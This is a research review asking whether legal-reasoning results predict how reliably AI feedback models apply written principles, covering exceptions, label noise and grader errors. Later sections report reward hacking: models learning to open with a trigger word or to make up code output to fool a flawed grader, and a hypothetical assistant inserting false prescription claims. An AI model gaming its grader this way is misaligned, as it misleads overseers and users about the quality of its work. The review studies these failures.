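Two safety benchmarks used in *LPG* are less demanding. They come without policies, so the researchers wrote a short list of rules for each example, and the list for any unsafe text always included the rule it broke. A classifier with a good general sense of harm could therefore do well on these benchmarks without reading the rules.

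A better test would pair the same text with two policies, one that forbids it and one that allows it. *Open-Domain Safety Policy Construction* (2026) uses a related design, changing only the policy while keeping the classifier and the texts the same, so differences in accuracy come from the policy's wording. *RewardAnything* (2025) introduces a benchmark that tests whether reward models can adapt their scores to a principle in the prompt.

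### Does anyone check the reasoning?

None of these studies grades a feedback model's reasoning under an AI principle step by step, as some legal studies do. Their accuracy figures measure only whether the model's conclusion is correct, and there is still no figure for how often feedback models reason without error.

The closest evidence comes from *Pressure Reveals Character* (2026), which compared Claude Opus 4.5's ratings of AI behaviour with those of 50 people. The scores matched well, with a correlation of 0.84, and were within one point of each other in 84 per cent of scenarios. But when the people and the model selected the criteria that justified their ratings, their choices of failed criteria had an overlap of only 0.11, on a scale where 1 means identical choices. Both could still be right, since a bad response may fail in several ways. The paper gives unclear criteria and the survey's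 design as other possible causes of the low overlap.

In the first stage of Constitutional AI training, the assistant criticised its own response under a principle and then revised it. Bai and colleagues noticed that the criticisms were often inaccurate or overstated, though they didn't count how often. The revisions were still generally less harmful than the original responses. For large models, skipping the criticism made little difference to how harmless the revisions were, so the revisions may not have depended much on the stated reasons.

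Even experts would find the reasoning difficult to mark. *Evaluating Large Language Model Performance on International Maritime Dangerous Goods Code Compliance* (2026) had two specialists review a Gemini model's grading of answers about shipping rules. The specialists agreed closely on whether its scores were valid (kappa 0.79). They agreed on the quality of its explanations 66 per cent of the time, only slightly more than the 61 per cent expected by chance (kappa 0.12). A similar study of feedback models would need a more exact marking guide, such as LegalBench's list of the inferences each case requires.

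## How far do legal results predict a feedback model's reliability?

The argument for applying the legal results to feedback models has two premises:

1. Lawyers and feedback models do the same basic task, which is to apply written language to new facts.
2. Mistakes in this task come from the form of a rule, such as an exception inside an exception, and not from its subject.

If both are true, a model that fails to apply exceptions in a tax statute should also fail to apply them in an AI principle. Because this conclusion is only about the kinds of mistakes a model makes, it doesn't imply that the best model at law will be the best grader.

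### Do feedback models apply the words they are given?

The first premise describes what developers ask a feedback model to do, but the model might instead judge responses by its own idea of harm. Nobody would notice as long as its judgments matched the principle.

Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026), in *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, asked 13 models whether users' requests were unsafe, first under an ordinary safety policy and then under two variants. One variant made every mention of self-harm safe and every mention of sexual content unsafe. On a multilingual set of requests, the variants should have changed more than 15 per cent of the verdicts, but the models changed only about 5 per cent. Removing the ordinary policy made almost no difference to their accuracy.

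The models could follow an unfamiliar rule when it didn't conflict with their training. Most correctly applied a policy under which only ball sports were unsafe. They also changed more than twice as many verdicts when the prompt kept the definitions but replaced "safe" and "unsafe" with "category 1" and "category 2". Accuracy under the variants rose in eight of ten comparisons, though often by only a few points, and fell by 19 points in one. The models had to answer without explaining themselves, and newer models that reason first might do better.

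*What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* (2026) describes a simpler check, in which researchers delete the rule that a text breaks and see whether the verdict changes to "safe". Two small models rarely changed their verdicts, which suggests they weren't relying on the rule.

In micro1's legal tests, models sometimes applied a familiar standard when the case file required a different one. This problem may be worse for feedback models, because developers train models much more on what counts as harmful than on legal questions such as who may sue in federal court. Legal tests could therefore overstate how closely a feedback model will follow a principle that departs from the usual view of harm.

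### Do mistakes depend on the form of the rule?

*SafePyramid* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) is the best test of the second premise outside law. Models read a written safety policy and a conversation between a user and an assistant, then list every rule the conversation breaks. At the first level, the rules are independent. The second level adds exceptions and extra conditions, and the third expresses similar structures in invented terms. GPT-5.5 listed exactly the right rules in 54.0 per cent of cases at the first level, 35.3 per cent at the second and 12.9 per cent at the third.

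Exceptions may not account for all of the first drop, because the average policy also grew from 16 rules to 29. If GPT-5.5 judged each rule equally well at both levels and made its mistakes independently, the extra rules alone would lower its score from 54 to about 33 per cent. Claude Opus 4.7's score fell from 58.1 to 30.4 per cent, below the figure of about 38 per cent that the same calculation predicts.

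The breakdown of errors is better evidence for the premise. At the second level, exceptions caused the most errors for most models, although they made up only about a fifth of the rules. A common mistake was to apply an exception because one phrase in the conversation resembled its condition, even though the rest of the conversation showed that the exception didn't apply. A model could easily make the same mistake with the invented medicine principle when a daughter asks about tablets that a doctor prescribed for her mother.

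Splitting up the task also helped, as it did with legal condition trees. When models judged one rule at a time with the relevant context already organised, GPT-5.5's score at the second level rose from 35.3 to 51.5 per cent. The score of GPT-OSS-Safeguard-120B, a model built to apply custom policies, rose from 2.0 to 42.3 per cent. Some of the apparent errors may be mistakes in the answer key, which language models produced by majority vote. Experts reviewed a sample of the key and agreed with more than 90 per cent of it.

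At the third level, GPT-5.5's score fell by almost two thirds although the average policy grew only slightly, to 33 rules. This counts against the premise, since unfamiliar vocabulary evidently matters as well as form. Subject also made a difference within law. In DeonticBench, the models mostly chose the wrong rule in housing cases but mostly got the facts wrong in tax cases.

Small changes in wording can also change a model's verdict. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) describes a case that a DeepSeek model rated safe three times in a row. The model rated the same case unsafe when the researchers replaced "must not" with "is prohibited from", and again when they moved the policy's exception to the front. The second premise is therefore only partly true. Exceptions cause problems in both fields, but how serious the problems are depends on the surrounding wording.

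### What is easier and harder about giving feedback

A feedback model's task is easier than most legal work in some ways. The principle it applies is in the prompt and is often a single sentence, though some developers supply a whole constitution. When the model only compares two responses, any mistake that affects both equally cancels out.

Other features make it harder, including vague words and principles that conflict without either one taking priority.

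When a rule is vague or conflicts with another, lawyers can look at how courts decided earlier cases. Most AI principles have no such precedents. A developer could write some, but models can misuse them. *Correct Precedents Induce Policy Violations in On-Device LLM Agents* (2026) tested small models that had to decide which actions a policy allowed. After correctly allowing one action, some models allowed a similar one that the policy forbade. One model approved two large refunds on the grounds that both had a manager's approval, when only one did.

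The responses also change during training, because the assistant learns to write whatever the grader rewards. Lawyers write to persuade judges too, but an opposing lawyer can point out the flaws. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies of faulty graders, describes one grader that caught 68 per cent of a weak model's wrong answers but only 17 per cent of a stronger model's. A feedback model's accuracy on a fixed set of responses may therefore be a poor predictor of its accuracy later in training.

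### Does skill at law predict skill at grading?

No study appears to have tested whether models that score higher on legal tasks are also better at judging AI responses against written principles. The closest evidence is about whether models that can answer a question can also judge answers to it.

*S2J* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2025) compared how well models solve problems with how well they judge answers, using questions from mathematics and other fields. Models that solved more problems were also better at choosing the correct answer from a pair. But individual models chose the wrong answer on 14 to 37 per cent of the problems they could solve themselves. When the prompt included the correct answer, every model's accuracy at choosing rose to about 95 per cent. Solving ability is therefore useful for comparing models, but it does not reliably show whether a model will judge a particular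 case correctly.

In *LegalRewardBench*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had models choose the better of two answers in 1,331 pairs, mostly about Chinese law. LegalOne-8B, a model specialised in law, chose correctly 74.7 per cent of the time, compared with 75.7 per cent for the general model Qwen3-8B. The specialist was seven points better on questions of legal knowledge but almost 16 points worse on legal writing. Legal training thus gave no clear advantage, even at grading legal answers. The result isn't conclusive, because it comes from one specialist model, and Qwen3-8B reasoned before answering while LegalOne-8B did not.

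Skill at grading carried over to a practical use. Huang and colleagues had ten of the graders each pick the best of four answers to other legal questions. Graders that scored higher on the grading benchmark picked better answers, with a rank correlation of 0.98. The test used only 50 questions from each of two benchmarks, but it suggests that developers should measure grading directly rather than infer it from scores on legal tasks.

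Alloula and colleagues found no significant correlation between how well models followed instructions and how well they judged safety, even though the principles a feedback model applies are a kind of instruction. General knowledge had a stronger relationship with safety judgment, with average correlations of 0.62 and 0.68 on their two main datasets. Both comparisons used only ten models. But if general knowledge predicts grading, legal scores probably will too, because more capable models do better at most things. Legal tests would therefore be useful for choosing a feedback model only if they predicted more than a general test does.

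### What wrong labels do to the trained assistant

How much a feedback model's mistakes harm the assistant depends on where they fall. Count a correct comparison as +1, because it pushes the trained model in the right direction, and a wrong one as −1. If a share *e* of the labels is wrong at random, the average signal is

(1 − e) × 1 + e × (−1) = 1 − 2e

With 10 per cent of labels wrong, the signal falls to 0.8 of its full strength but still points in the right direction, so more data can make up much of the loss. With 50 per cent wrong, it falls to zero. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a training formula that corrects for random errors by dividing by this fraction, which is impossible when half the labels are wrong.

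Gupta and Joshi give a similar result for a grader that passes or fails single responses. The signal is one minus the sum of the share of bad responses that the grader passes and the share of good responses that it fails.

Experiments broadly support this. Gupta and Joshi describe a study in which researchers reversed the rewards on 40 per cent of the mathematics questions used to train a model. The model still scored 72.0 per cent on a test, compared with 75.9 per cent when trained with correct rewards. But in the same study, training a Llama model failed badly when the rewards were reversed on only 30 per cent of questions.

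Labeling errors that follow a pattern do more damage than random ones. Cho, Kim and Kim (2026), in *Learning Where It Matters*, trained a small model on people's preferences between pairs of responses, after reversing some of the labels. They reversed labels either at random or based on response length, with the length-based reversals making shorter responses win more often. The table shows how often the model preferred the right response after training with DPO, a standard method that trains directly on comparisons.

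| Rate of reversed labels | Random | By length |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 63.3% | 63.3% |
| 10% | 62.3% | 51.7% |
| 20% | 62.9% | 54.3% |
| 30% | 58.5% | 54.3% |
| 40% | 57.0% | 52.0% |

Random errors at a rate of 10 per cent lowered the score by one point, while errors linked to length at the same rate brought the model close to the 50 per cent expected from guessing. The scores don't fall steadily, so small differences between rows mean little. A method designed to tolerate wrong labels did better at 10 per cent, falling from 66.2 to 62.1, but it dropped to 49.2 at 20 per cent.

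Real labels are unlikely to contain only random errors. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) estimates that 39 per cent of the labels are wrong in HH-RLHF, a widely used set of human preferences from Anthropic, and notes that people disagree more about complex or ambiguous prompts. Some of the labels counted as wrong may therefore reflect reasonable differences of opinion.

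#### A grader that is wrong about every exception

Suppose a feedback model judges 1,000 comparisons under the medicine principle. In 950 of them the exception doesn't apply, and the model is always right. In the other 50 a doctor has prescribed the medicine for the person who will take it, and the model always wrongly prefers the response without a dose. Its accuracy is 95 per cent, and the average signal is 0.9.

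| Errors | Accuracy | Signal on ordinary cases | Signal on exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% at random | 95% | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Every exception | 95% | 1 | −1 |

If the grader's errors are random, about 47 or 48 of the 50 exceptions still get the right label. If the grader gets every exception wrong, the labels consistently train the model to apply the rule without its exception, and more comparisons from the same grader reinforce the mistake. Whatever its overall accuracy, the grader has to be right about more than half of the exceptions for its labels to favour the correct answer on them overall. Labels that record probabilities can reduce the damage, because a wrong answer has less influence on training when the grader is only 55 per cent sure of it.

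#### Mistakes that the assistant can exploit

Some of a grader's mistakes become more common during training because the model learns to trigger them. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, trained small models on arithmetic with a grader that usually checked the answer but accepted anything containing a particular word. When the word was "Certainly", the model learned to open with it, and its accuracy stopped improving at a mediocre level. When the word was "python", the model learned to write code and make up the output, and its accuracy fell almost to zero. The grader's error rate at the start did not predict these outcomes, and random errors mostly only slowed learning.

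A dropped exception is different because it depends on the user's request, and the assistant can't make such requests more common. Gupta and Joshi find that errors of this kind either reduce accuracy gradually or have a limited effect. The assistant would give poor answers to people with prescriptions, but the error wouldn't affect its answers to everyone else.

A grader could also make the opposite mistake and accept an exception whenever a response mentions one. The assistant could then learn to write "since your doctor has prescribed this" before stating any dose. Models wrongly applied exceptions in *SafePyramid*, which suggests that this is possible, although those models were responding to phrases anywhere in a conversation. A developer should therefore test a feedback model on both real exceptions and false claims that an exception applies.

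Most of this research concerns mathematics and code. In Gupta and Joshi's review, 44 of the 46 studies that trained a model used one from the Qwen family. Researchers do not yet know how strongly these effects appear when an assistant learns from a constitution.

### Predictions that developers could check

If the legal findings carry over, four things should be true of feedback models.

| Prediction | Legal finding behind it | Result that would count against it |
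|---|---|---|
| Failures gather at exceptions | In RuleWeaver, models did worst on rules with exceptions | Equal accuracy on exceptions and on ordinary cases of similar length |
| Verdicts look better than reasons | All 24 models tested on Chinese law scored higher on conclusions than on reasoning | Experts accept the reasons as often as the verdicts |
| Graders are lenient | GPT-4o gave 85 to 90 points to three Polish judgments that failed | Graders reject good responses as often as they accept bad ones |
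| Accuracy shifts with updates | Claude Opus 4.6 went from 61 to 67 correct answers out of 68 within weeks | Stable verdicts on the same test over several months |

*SafePyramid* supports the first prediction. *Judging the Justification* (2026) offers some support for the second. It describes graders that chose the right response on standard tests but gave flawed reasons. These graders also did poorly when researchers used them to train other models, so flawed reasons may be a sign that a grader is unreliable even when its verdicts are right.

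The evidence on leniency is mixed. Gupta and Joshi report that a weak grader of answers to science questions marked as met 19.8 per cent of the criteria that an answer failed, and marked as failed 4.4 per cent of those it met. But a grader of mathematics answers accepted only 2 per cent of wrong answers and rejected 39 per cent of right ones. Testing the fourth prediction requires rerunning the same test over time.

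The first prediction is the most informative. Leniency and unannounced updates could affect any model that grades, so finding them in feedback models would be weak evidence that *legal* results carry over.

### An experiment that would test the inference

A direct test would give the same models the same rule in different settings. Here is an invented rule with a nested exception:

- **Legal version:** A company may not publish a customer's home address unless the customer has agreed in writing. An agreement by someone under 18 does not count.
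- **Feedback version:** Choose the response that leaves out a person's home address, unless the person has agreed in writing to share it. In that case, choose the more complete response. An agreement by someone under 18 does not count.
- **Version in made-up words:** A dorn may not be glaved unless someone has tisked it. Tisking a red dorn does not count.

Each version would have matching cases that change one decisive fact, such as whether Sam is 17 or 18 when he signs. Researchers would need perhaps 50 such rules, ranging from a single condition to nested exceptions. If mistakes come from the rule's form, a model that fails on Sam's age in the legal version should usually fail on it in the other two. Researchers should also run the feedback version without the principle, and again with the principle reversed, to test whether the model's answers depend on it.

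Experts would score the reasons separately from the verdicts. *AdaGuard* (2026) has a suitable marking guide for the reasons, which covers whether the grader identified the fact that decides the case and stayed faithful to the policy's text. *RubricEval* (2026) offers a template for the verdicts. In each of its 3,486 tests, the grader decides whether a response meets one criterion. A separate set of vague principles would have no answer key, so the grader's verdicts on it would have to be compared with how people's opinions divide.

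The analysis should compare individual cases as well as overall scores. With 20 models, a correlation of 0.5 between legal and feedback scores would have a 95 per cent confidence interval from about 0.07 to 0.77, which is too wide to be much use. The analysis should also adjust for general ability. *Do Before You Judge* (2025) uses a suitable method, partial correlation, to test question by question whether models that can answer a question also judge answers to it correctly. If legal mistakes still predicted feedback mistakes on the same form of rule after this adjustment, that would support using legal results to predict a feedback model's reliability. If only general ability predicted feedback mistakes, developers could skip the legal tests.

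A second stage would train small assistants on three sets of 1,000 comparisons. One set would have correct labels, one would have 50 random errors, and one would have errors on all 50 exceptions. If the calculation is right, the first two assistants will learn the exception about equally well and the third will learn to ignore it. Researchers should repeat the training several times on each set, because Cho and colleagues' uneven results suggest that a single run could mislead.
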